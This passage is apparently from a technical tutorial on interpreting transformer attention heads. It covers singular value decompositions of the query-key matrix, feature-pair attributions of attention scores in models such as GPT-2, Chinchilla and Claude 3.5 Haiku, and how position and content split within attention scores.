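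One head can therefore do several unrelated jobs, as Gould and colleagues had also found in their work on successor heads. According to Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, *Beyond Components* (2025) showed that intervening along individual singular directions can switch some of a head's separate computations on or off.

The labels are weaker evidence than the intervention. Each label gets an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how well it predicts which texts activate a direction. The labels for the festival piece scored 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing, but the labels for many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues also note that the labeling method can produce plausible explanations even for random directions, so a high score doesn't show that a direction is worth explaining. They labeled what heads read but not what the heads write, so the claim that this head adds a Halloween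 meaning to "pumpkin" goes beyond the evidence from the attention experiment.

Another test compared heads by their first QK pieces. Heads with similar first pieces tended to have similar attention patterns, but the correlation was slight. A slight correlation is unsurprising if later pieces often determine where a head attends.

### Whether a singular direction is a feature

These methods are most useful if singular directions correspond to features, the directions the model uses to represent particular properties of the text. They may not correspond, because singular directions are always at right angles to each other and features needn't be.

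Suppose a head should match query feature (1, 0) with one key feature and query feature (0.6, 0.8) with another, and the two key features are perpendicular. Adding the two matches gives a matrix with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63. Its first query direction points along (2, 1), halfway between the two query features, and its second is perpendicular to the first. An analyst would find one direction for "either feature" and another for the difference between them, but neither would be one of the original features.

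Singular directions are also not unique when singular values are equal. The toy head's W_QK has two pieces with singular value 3, so we could just as well use one piece that matches "token 0 plus token 1" with "token 2 plus token 3" and another that matches the two differences. Real singular values are rarely identical, but close ones make the directions unstable. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinate axes as its singular directions, and changing both zeros to 0.01 turns those directions by about 32 degrees. The subspace that such pieces span can still be stable, so it is safer to interpret them as a group.

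Franco, Loughridge and Crovella give a theoretical reason to expect singular directions to line up with features. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that should attend when one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The head developed one large singular value, whose two singular directions matched the two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned to match 20 pairs of features, and all 20 pairs lined up with singular directions.

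They also proved what the head learns when a single pair matters. If x is the query feature and y the key feature, the trained W_QK has one piece, with these directions:

```
q_1 is proportional to S_X^{-1} x        S_X = sum of x_m x_m^T over all destination features
k_1 is proportional to S_Y^{-1} y        S_Y = sum of y_m y_m^T over all source features
```

If the features spread out equally in all directions, S_X is a multiple of the identity and q_1 points exactly along x. Otherwise it doesn't. With only the two query features from the example above, and a head that should respond to (1, 0), the formula gives q_1 = (0.8, −0.6). The head ignores the other feature because q_1 is perpendicular to it, but the cosine similarity between q_1 and the feature it detects is only 0.8. So a singular direction is best understood as a detector for a feature, and multiplying it by S_X recovers the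 direction of the feature itself.

Features in real models are spread unevenly. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used sparse autoencoder features to estimate how uneven they are in GPT-2, then built the same unevenness into their small model. The average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75, even near the most uneven case.

The small model also suggests an answer to the problem of perpendicular directions. During training, the features that the head used became perpendicular to the others, because overlap made them harder to reconstruct. In a run with four pairs, the most important pair lined up with the head by about step 1,500, and the next by about step 4,000. If real models do the same, the singular directions would be perpendicular because the important features are.

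The step from the small model to real models is the least certain part of the argument. The small model has one head, so its features can be arranged to suit that head. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small share one residual stream, so the features can't be arranged to suit all of them. Even in the small model, when the head had to match more pairs than it had dimensions, the least important features began to share singular directions, though most directions still matched a single feature. The researchers couldn't observe features directly in real models, so they tested the prediction that only a few pieces should contribute to a score. The rotation experiment in Pythia-160M supports this prediction, but the evidence is indirect, and the researchers acknowledge that some singular directions might instead follow directions that many features have in common.

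Some methods split the weights without using the SVD. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the attention weights of a small model into what it calls parameter subcomponents. In that model, two subcomponents of W_K with overlapping roles work with similar but not identical subcomponents of W_V. The SVD can't show a link like this because it treats W_QK and W_OV separately.

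## What makes a query match a key

The singular directions of W_QK come from the matrix itself, and we then have to work out what each one responds to. We can also start from features we have already interpreted and use W_QK to compute how much each pair adds to an attention score.

### A score as a sum over feature pairs

Suppose the destination vector is a sum of features f_m, each multiplied by an activation a_m that measures how strongly the feature is present. The source vector is a sum of features g_n with activations b_n. The score is a bilinear form, so it multiplies out into one term per pair:

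```
x_i = sum of a_m f_m        x_j = sum of b_n g_n

score_ij = sum of a_m b_n (f_m^T W_QK g_n)   over all pairs m, n
```

The number f_m^T W_QK g_n is what the pair adds to the score when both activations are 1. These numbers form a table like the full QK circuit, with features in place of tokens. Here is one for a made-up head with two features on each side:

| Destination feature | Source is a name | Source is a number |
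| --- | --- | --- |
| A name comes next | 4 | −2 |
| A date comes next | −1 | 3 |

At one destination, "a name comes next" has activation 1 and "a date comes next" has activation 0.5. There are three sources. "Mary" has only the name feature, "1945" has only the number feature, and the "XIV" in "Louis XIV" has both, all with activation 1. The scores are:

```
Mary    1·4 + 0.5·(-1)                       =  3.5
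1945    1·(-2) + 0.5·3                       = -0.5
XIV     1·4 + 0.5·(-1) + 1·(-2) + 0.5·3      =  3.0
```

Softmax gives weights of 0.62, 0.01 and 0.37, so the head attends mostly to "Mary". If the −2 in the table were 0, the scores would be 3.5, 1.5 and 5, and "XIV" would get 0.80 of the attention. The negative pair determines which source gets the most attention, but a list of the largest positive pairs would leave it out.

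The expansion works for any way of splitting up the two vectors. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) treats each term as a rule in which one feature earlier in the text and another at the current position make an output feature more or less likely.

Other methods split the weights instead of the vectors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes the score at each distance between tokens as a sum over pairs of parameter subcomponents. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to the heads that process the sentences about Mary and John. In L4H11, which attends to the previous token, some of the strongest pairs match a query component for tokens that follow a name with a key component for names.

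### Why large entries can mislead

The largest entries in such a table are not a reliable guide to where the head attends. As with the full QK circuit, softmax compares only sources for the same destination. If the columns are names and numbers, and the row for "a name comes next" is (9, 9) while the row for "a date comes next" is (0, 2), the 9s favor names and numbers equally, and the 2 favors numbers over names.

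Splitting queries and keys into an average part and a specific part separates these effects:

```
q · k = q_mean · k_mean + q_specific · k_mean
      + q_mean · k_specific + q_specific · k_specific
```

The two terms with k_mean are the same for every source, so they cancel in the softmax. The term q_mean · k_specific favors the same sources at every destination. Only q_specific · k_specific depends on both the destination and the source. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plots all four terms for a head on an example text. It then breaks down the interaction between two positions by feature, and one feature pair is much stronger than any other.

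A large entry can also belong to a pair that rarely matters. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* that the table's entries are computed for features of unit size. An entry of 5 adds only 0.1 to the score if the activations are 0.1 and 0.2, while an entry of 1 adds 6 if the activations are 3 and 2. Some pairs may never occur together in the right order. Training then puts no pressure on their entries to be small, and the model may even place such features close together to save space.

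Finally, most variation in scores has little effect on attention weights. If one source scores 12 and another −3, raising the second score to 3 changes its weight from practically zero to about 0.0001.

### A head that ignores the query

The QK circuit is easiest to understand when it has only one important piece. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models started from different random weights and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

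The first singular value of the full QK circuit is about 7,800, and the second is about 13. The first query singular vector is nearly constant, at about 1/8 for each of the 64 possible tokens, while the first key singular vector rises steadily with the number. So the current token barely affects where the head attends. Each step up in the source number adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4.

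For source numbers 39, 40, 41 and 42, these figures give attention weights of about 0.02, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.72. The OV circuit copies the attended numbers, on average raising each number's own logit by about 21.7 more than any other's. With these weights, the model would favor 42 over 41 by roughly 11 logits.

This is an example, in a trained model, of the blind spot in Sanyal and colleagues' importance score. The score would give a very low rank to the only piece that matters, because its query side barely varies.

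Gross and colleagues used their explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves the full 99.92% accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. A proof that treats the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path separately takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3%. A proof that also replaces the QK circuit with a low-rank approximation takes about 4 million operations and guarantees 67.5%.

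The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume that whatever it leaves unexplained combines in the worst possible way. Even in a model this simple, the weights contain small errors with no apparent structure, and under that assumption they add up. Approximating the QK circuit is only a small part of the problem, since a similar proof without that step guarantees 70.2%.

### Correct Letter heads in Chinchilla

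*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies Correct Letter heads in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Given a multiple-choice question, these heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's logit.

In a multiple-choice prompt, each letter comes before its answer, and a position can't receive information from later positions, so the key at "B" can't encode whether answer B is right. Earlier heads move information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where it shapes the query. The match would then be between something like "the second item is right" in the query and "this is the second item" in the key.

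The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,024 questions and subtracted the averages, leaving the specific parts, q_specific and k_specific. Only the term q_specific · k_specific distinguished the correct letter from the others. They then reduced the specific parts to three dimensions, which kept 65% to 80% of their variance. After this reduction, the heads worked as well as before on questions with the labels A, B, C and D.

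We should expect three dimensions for four labels, because four points always fit in three dimensions. Here the four groups of keys form a tetrahedron. The result shows that differences between keys with the same label hardly matter at these positions, but it doesn't show that W_QK itself has low rank.

The explanation held up less well when the labels changed. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made little difference, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were closer to their averages. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use a mixture of a general "Nth item in a list" feature and something specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did the task badly, and the heads paid almost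 no attention to the numbers.

### Learning which pairs matter

Both studies began with a task simple enough that one could guess what the head should match. Wynroe and Sharkey instead tried to learn the important feature pairs for whole layers of GPT-2 Small. For each of layers 2, 6 and 10, they trained one sparse dictionary for queries and one for keys, each with 2,400 features. Each dictionary reads the residual stream and produces the queries or keys of all 12 heads. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the attention pattern, so the dictionaries could ignore variation in queries and keys that softmax makes irrelevant.

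Combining the dictionaries gives a table of about 69 million entries, one for each combination of query feature, key feature and head. The researchers then trained a mask to remove as many entries as possible while keeping the attention pattern accurate, which left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries, less than 0.1% of the total. That figure overstates the sparsity, because 80% to 95% of the features had stopped activating during training. Among the features still in use, the mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs.

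The method found a plausible query-key match for two heads that other researchers had already studied. L10H0 copies names and L10H7 suppresses them, but on the Mary and John sentences both have the same strongest pair of features. The query feature is active where a name would fit next, and the key feature is active on names. The two heads differ in what they write, as we would expect if the QK and OV circuits have separate functions.

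One query feature active on a large share of tokens matched a key feature active only at the start of the text. Such a query feature could switch heads off by sending their attention to this default position.

A comparison with ordinary training suggests that attention uses only part of what queries and keys contain. Dictionaries trained to reproduce the queries and keys themselves needed about 16,000 features to get similarly good patterns. Those dictionaries weren't carefully tuned, though, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

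Many of the learned pairs remained hard to interpret, and the researchers warn that it is easy to see meaning in a pair where there is none. The reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance, but this is a lenient test because removing attention patterns did less damage than removing other parts of the model. The method also has to start from the full table, which would become enormous in a large model.

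### Attributing scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer but learned nothing about attention itself. Each vector becomes a sum of active features, a constant (the bias) and an error that the features miss:

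```
score_ij = (features_i + bias + error_i)^T W_QK (features_j + bias + error_j)
```

They multiply this out and sort the terms by size. With 100 active features on each side, one score for one head has 102² = 10,404 terms.

To decide which scores to examine, the researchers first find the heads that carry a feature's influence from one position to another. A head's share of that influence is the product of its attention weight, the activations of both features, and v_t^T W_OV v_s, where v_s is the source feature and v_t is the feature it affects. This last term has the same form as an entry of the full OV circuit, again with features in place of tokens.

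In one test, a model reads a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and it predicts "Sally". The heads important to this prediction match on names in general and on names of aunts and uncles in particular. When researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model began predicting generic aunt names instead. They needed fewer than half as many interventions when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

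Several matches can contribute to one score. If the text is about "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after "Aunt Mary", one pair matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary" and another matches the aunt-or-uncle name feature with itself. The cross terms are weak, so the head's table for this text has rank at least 2. Several other pairs contribute as well.

Two models can solve similar multiple-choice tasks with different query-key matches. In Haiku, the important heads attend to tokens in or just after the right answer, where earlier layers can already have marked it as correct. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) label the matching features "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" and "correct answer". The bias interacts with the "correct answer" feature too, which gives these heads some tendency to attend to right answers in any context. In Chinchilla, the heads attended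 to the letter before the answer, so the query had to specify which item was right.

Kamath and colleagues' clearest use of negative pairs comes from questions with a yes or no answer. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses two groups of heads that attend from the color to "banana". They give opposite signs to the same pairs:

| Feature pair | "Concordance" heads | "Discordance" heads |
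| --- | --- | --- |
| yellow and banana | positive | negative |
| red and banana | negative | positive |

One group of heads attends when the color fits and writes that the statement is plausible, while a second group attends when it doesn't fit and writes that something is wrong. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. Adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one on the query side changed the answer from yes to no. The experiments showed no clear sign that the model first works out the right color and then compares it with the one in the question.

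The same heads seem to check sums. In 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers spaced 5 apart are active at "23". They interact positively with "5" in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads. If 6 replaces the 5, the signs reverse.

The method explains one attention score at a time, so it doesn't explain why other sources scored lower. The terms for those sources are available, but someone has to search them by hand for the inhibitory ones. The error terms can also hide the cause of a feature. For example, the researchers couldn't trace how Haiku decides that 1945 is a correct answer, because the inputs from other tokens were mostly in those terms. They also left the effect of position for later work.

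Feature pairs collected from a few texts can miss a rule that a direct test finds easily. Haiku's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part to the first. The attributions paired a feature for the suffix with a feature for "1", which suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

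In another head, queries match poorly with the keys of closely related tokens. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The country's query and the keys of its own cities had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the relation.

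The pattern was much harder to find in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The strongest feature pair matched an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature that an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The two tokens alone don't explain the match, because it depends on what earlier layers have added to them.

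### Isolating a chosen feature with covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training dictionaries altogether. They choose a feature, such as the category of an item, and collect a large set of queries. For each query q, they take a key k+ that matches it on this feature and a key k− that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute:

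```
ΔC = average of q (k+)^T  -  average of q (k-)^T
```

The result is a d_head × d_head matrix. Anything that affects both kinds of key equally cancels out. Suppose the first coordinate of each query and key is the chosen feature, with value 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is unrelated and varies independently. The first average is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and the second is [[−1, 0], [0, 0]], so their difference, ΔC, is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Its SVD has one nonzero component, which picks out the first coordinate in both queries and keys. In general, the number of important components estimates how many dimensions the feature uses.

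Lee and colleagues tested this on a small head that had to find one of 16 items from two hidden features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when d_head was larger than the total number of dimensions the two features needed. When it wasn't, the head packed both features into shared dimensions and the estimates were wrong.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B pick out items of a requested category from a list. In these heads, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, gave a ΔC of rank 1. Swapping the category part of two keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, moved much more attention between them than swapping a random five-dimensional part, but it didn't move all of the attention.

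The rank of 1 is weaker evidence of a simple feature than it appears. If every query for "fruits" is nearly the same vector, ΔC is close to the outer product of that vector and the average difference between the two kinds of key. This product has rank 1 however complicated the keys are.

A second task lists nine objects and the box that holds each one, then asks which box holds the jam. The models can find the right box by the order in which the pairs appeared or by the identity of the word "jam". Order took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and word identity took up 9 or 10. Swapping both the order and word identity parts of the keys moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping only one part moved some of it.

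Projecting a query onto these two sets of directions also splits each score into an order part, a word part and a remainder. In one example head, the word part was generally larger than the order part, and some of the score remained unexplained. The split depends on choices that don't affect the model. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever set the analyst removes first. The projection also depends on the angles between queries, which change if the analyst inserts a matrix M between W_Q and W_K, although rotary embeddings leave much less freedom to choose M.

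## Position and content when position is added to the input

The full QK circuit scores only tokens, so it gives two copies of the same token the same score wherever they appear. Even a simple task can require position. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu trained a model with a single attention layer to output the previous token, so after A B C D it should output C. Such a model needs position vectors to reliably copy a token by its place in the text, and when it has them, it learns a previous-token head, which attends one step back.

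GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues add sinusoidal position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, so W_V never receives them. The attention scores expand the same way in both designs.

### Four terms in every score

Let e_i be the column of W_E for the token at position i, and p_i the vector for the position itself. In the first layer, ignoring layer normalization, the score is:

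```
score_ij = (e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j)

         = e_i^T W_QK e_j      token-token
         + e_i^T W_QK p_j      token-position
         + p_i^T W_QK e_j      position-token
         + p_i^T W_QK p_j      position-position
```

The first term is an entry of the full QK circuit. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* abbreviates that matrix as EQKE, with E for the embedding. A head in which one term dominates behaves in a recognizable way:

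| Dominant term | Resulting head |
| --- | --- |
| token-token | a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token |
| token-position | a head that attends to the start of the text when the current token is, say, a comma |
| position-token | a head that favors certain source tokens, such as "the", whatever the current token |
| position-position | a previous-token head |

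GPT-2 has clear examples of duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The examples for the two mixed terms simply follow from the algebra.

Some models separate these terms by design. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes a model that keeps each token's content and relative position in two vectors and handles them with separate matrices. The paper argues that a model needs both mixed terms, because how much one word should attend to another depends on their contents and the distance between them.

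In GPT-2, all four terms use the same W_QK. Sharing the matrix constrains them less if tokens and positions occupy different dimensions. For example, if token vectors used only coordinates 0 and 1 and position vectors used only coordinates 2 and 3, each term would depend on its own 2 by 2 block of W_QK. Training could then set the four blocks independently, up to the limit on the rank of W_QK.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out the expansion for GPT-2's first layer with layer normalization included. The learned constant in the queries adds two terms that depend only on the source, one for its token and one for its position. They attribute GPT-2's high attention to the first token of a text to layer normalization.

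One can use the token-token term to look for heads that join fragments of words and names, without running the model on any text. When the current token is "iens", the source token with the highest token-token score in both L0H4 and L0H7 is "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", the three highest-scoring source tokens in L0H7 are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

Kamoda and colleagues then measured how well each head's token-token term ranks such partners above other tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. L0H7 scored 0.88, L0H11 scored 0.81, and L0H5 scored 0.29. But a high score doesn't mean that a head attends to the adjacent token, where the other half of a word usually is. Whether it does depends on the terms that contain p_j.

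### Selecting a distance with a rotation

A head's W_QK has limited rank, so it can't store a separate preference for every pair of positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that sinusoidal position vectors offer an easier way to encode positional preferences, because shifting one by a fixed number of positions is the same as multiplying it by a fixed rotation matrix, which W_QK can contain.

Take p_n = (cos n, sin n), with angles in radians, and let W_QK turn a vector by one step:

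```
W_QK = | cos 1  -sin 1 |  =  | 0.54  -0.84 |
       | sin 1   cos 1 |     | 0.84   0.54 |

W_QK p_{n-d} = p_{n-d+1}

score = p_n · p_{n-d+1} = cos(d - 1)
```

The rotation shifts each source token's position one step forward before the comparison, so the score is highest for the previous token. If the identity matrix replaced the rotation, the score would be highest at distance 0. *Momentum Attention* (2026) derives the identity case for ordinary sinusoidal encodings, where the position-position term is a sum of cosines of the distance, one for each frequency.

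One frequency isn't enough, because the cosine repeats about every 6.28 steps. The table compares it with a head that adds two slower frequencies, 1/2 and 1/10, each in its own plane and with its own one-step rotation:

| Distance | Frequency 1 only | Frequencies 1, 1/2 and 1/10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
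| 64 | 0.99 | 2.98 |

With frequency 1 alone, the token seven steps back scores almost as high as the previous token. Making W_QK ten times larger raises the scores to only 9.6 and 10, so the previous token still gets only about 1.5 times as much attention as the one seven steps back.

The slower frequencies remove the false matches at 7 and 45 but leave one at 64, because the slowest plane completes a turn about every 63 positions. To rule out such matches, the slowest plane's turn must be longer than the longest text the model reads. In the encoding of Vaswani and colleagues, the frequencies run from 1 down to nearly 1/10,000, so the slowest turn takes about 60,000 positions. Slow frequencies alone would be poor at telling neighbors apart, because at frequency 1/10 the scores at distances 1 and 2 differ by only 0.005. Each frequency takes up two of the head's dimensions, so a head with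 a d_head of 64 has room for at most 32 frequencies.

### The shape of GPT-2's position vectors

The position vectors that GPT-2 learns during training have a regular shape. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance among GPT-2 Small's 1,024 position vectors, and that the vectors form a helix in those dimensions. The same shape appears in eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia plotted, though much less clearly in GPT-2 XL. The first and last positions are outliers, and in OpenAI's models, leaving out the first 100 positions makes the helix cleaner.

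Each step along a regular helix combines the same rotation with the same shift along its axis. Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested that this lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens from anywhere in the text. The shift also separates positions a full turn apart, which would coincide on a circle. Yedidia also found that token vectors lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so GPT-2 comes fairly close to the separate blocks in the example above.

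Kamoda and colleagues describe the same vectors as the sum of a linear component and a sinusoidal one. The linear component resembles ALiBi, a scheme that lowers each score in proportion to distance. A head that scores later positions higher favors nearby tokens, because the mask hides everything after the destination. In the first layer, the two components together favor nearby sources regardless of what the tokens are.

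### Scores add, but weights multiply

Softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product. If we collect the terms that depend on the source's position in one group and those that depend on its token in another, the attention weight becomes:

```
A_ij = kernel_ij · content_ij / (sum of kernel_im · content_im over all m ≤ i)
```

The positional kernel is the softmax of the position group alone. In the first layer, it is the pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. The content factor is the exponential of the token group.

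Suppose three sources have kernel values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the first has a content factor of 8 while the others have 1. The products are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum, 1.7, gives weights of 0.47, 0.18 and 0.35. A strong content match can thus draw attention to a position the head would otherwise mostly ignore. If the third source also has a content factor of 8, the weights become 0.14, 0.05 and 0.81, so the first source loses most of its attention although neither of its own factors has changed.

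In GPT-2 this split is approximate, because layer normalization divides e_j + p_j by a scale that depends on both. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, works around this by defining the content part of a key as the key its token would have at the destination position. The position part is the difference between the source and destination position vectors, divided by a typical length.

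For the six first-layer heads in Gibson's study, the approximate attention pattern typically places about 5% of the attention on different sources than the exact pattern does. All six heads spread their attention widely, so this figure is weak evidence about heads that concentrate on a few nearby tokens. In a separate post, Gibson (2025) shows that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which keeps the normalization scale fairly steady.

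### Kernels in GPT-2 Small

Gibson finds three types of kernel in the first layer. They keep roughly the same shape as the destination moves along the text, and they depend only weakly on the current token. *Positional kernels of attention heads* lists which heads have which type:

| Kernel | First-layer heads | Good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local, covering about five tokens | 3, 4, 7 | joining fragments and short phrases |
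| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | averaging over the surrounding text |
| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | finding something anywhere in the text |

This adds positional information missing from the token-token scores of Kamoda and colleagues. L0H7 and L0H11 both scored well at matching fragments, but only L0H7 has a local kernel. L0H11 would give a matching token nearly the same weight whether it was one step back or 300, so it seems less suited to assembling words.

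Heads can also have similar content factors but different kernels. L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H5 attends to them almost evenly across the text, while L0H1 and L0H10 attend more to nearby copies. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes L0H1's attention as falling off exponentially with distance.

The split is most useful for heads with broad kernels and weak content factors. For these heads, the denominator in the formula for A_ij is an average over many tokens, so it changes little within one kind of text. Gibson measured the denominators on one sample text, treated them as constants, and combined six slowly decaying heads into one weighted sum over the preceding tokens. Multiplying the terms of this sum by a neuron's input weights shows how much each vocabulary token raises or lowers the neuron's activation when it appears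 nearby.

For neuron 704, tokens such as "favour", "BBC" and "NHS" have the highest numbers, and tokens such as "color", "Texas" and "mom" have the lowest. The neuron evidently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. *Positional kernels of attention heads* notes that the neuron's strongest examples in ordinary web text are mostly lists of prices with "£" signs, which had led some automated methods to label it a currency neuron.

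The constants are a weak point because L0H6 and L0H8 give extra weight to common words like "the", so their denominators vary with how many such words a text contains. *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates errors of up to 25% for these two heads on ordinary prose, and Gibson finds that computer code falls well outside the usual range.

### How previous-token heads find the previous token

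A previous-token head could use the rotation, but the early ones in GPT-2 Small, such as L2H2 and L3H3, use a cruder method. Their scores rise steadily with the source's position, and the mask removes every source after the destination. The destination itself would then score highest, but these heads also give a lower score to any source that resembles the destination, so the previous token scores highest instead.

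For example, suppose the score rises by 1 per position and the penalty for a match is 4:

| Distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position part | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty for a match | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

If the previous token is the same word as the current one, it receives the penalty too, and the weight of 0.64 moves to the token two steps back. The real heads have the same problem with repeated tokens.

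L4H11 is far more precise. On average, it attends to the previous token about a hundred times as much as to a token at the next most attended distance. Yet averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbors share one vector, hardly changes its attention pattern. Preventing heads in layers 0 to 3 from attending to the previous position at every fifth token does disturb the pattern. L4H11 therefore seems to collect information that rougher previous-token heads have already written to the residual stream.

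L2H2 and L3H3 also keep their patterns when the original position vectors are averaged within blocks of ten, so they must read position from somewhere else. Heads that attend evenly to all tokens so far can supply it. In GPT-2, each value contains part of the source token's position vector, so the output of such a head at position i includes W_OV times the average of p_1 to p_i. This average changes smoothly with i even when the original vectors are averaged within blocks.

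### Splitting by averages

From the second layer on, the residual stream is no longer just a token vector plus a position vector, so there is nothing to read off directly. We can still define a position part by averaging. Collect the vectors at a given layer for many texts, and write each one as:

```
x(text, i) = overall mean + position part_i + text part + remainder
```

The position part is the average over all texts at position i, minus the overall mean. The text part is the average over all positions in one text, minus the overall mean. The remainder is what is left of the vector after subtracting the overall mean and both parts. Two-way analysis of variance uses the same arithmetic. For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, and one text has 1 and 3 at its two positions while another has 5 and 9. The overall mean is 4.5, the position parts are −1.5 and 1.5, and the text parts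 are −2.5 and 2.5. For the first text at position 1, the mean and the two parts add up to 0.5. The actual value is 1, so the remainder is 0.5.

Substituting this into a score gives sixteen terms, one for each pairing of the four pieces at the destination with the four at the source. Half of them drop out, because the overall mean and the text part are the same for every source in a text, and adding the same constant to every source's score doesn't change the softmax. The choice among sources therefore depends only on their position parts and remainders. A previous-token head built on a rotation would use the term that pairs the two position parts. A head that matches tokens would use the term that pairs the two remainders, since the text part can't distinguish one token in a text from another.

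*Positional kernels of attention heads* applies a similar idea to the keys. Averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 web texts gives their position part up to a constant. A softmax over the scores from this part gives the kernel. To compare kernels, the post uses an effective token count, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared kernel values. A kernel spread evenly over m tokens has a count of m, and one with values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a count of about 2.7. The calculation leaves out the first few positions because later heads often use the start token as their default position.

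The kernels of later layers fall into the same three types. Local kernels are common in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-2 Small. The induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 have nearly uniform kernels, as we would expect from heads that look for a match anywhere in the text.

### Where the split fails

An average over texts may contain more than position. If most texts in the collection begin with a headline, the averages for the first few positions will also contain whatever headlines have in common. A different collection would give a different position part for the same model.

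Averages also depend on which content earlier heads attend to most. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) shows this for the output of a first-layer head, assuming that values carry no position information. The first token can attend only to itself, so its average output is the average value. If every later token spread its attention evenly, its average output would be the same, and no position signal would arise. But heads weight some values more than others, so the later averages differ from the first. The "position" part therefore partly reflects which content the head weights most heavily.

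The opposite error happens when a model builds its own position signals from content. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* looks for a signal that gives a word's place in its sentence. It suggests that heads may count from an anchor such as a period or comma, and finds that the signal is harder to read for later words. The third word of a sentence may be at position 3 in one text and position 240 in another, so averaging by position leaves most of this signal in the remainder. A head that attends to the start of the current sentence would then appear to match content. The "Nth item in a list" feature behind Chinchilla's Correct Letter heads poses the same problem.

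MLPs mix position and content further. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes a neuron that activates when the current token has appeared before, but only if the earlier copy is far enough back. Its activation depends jointly on the tokens and the distance between them, so we can't write it as a position part plus a content part.

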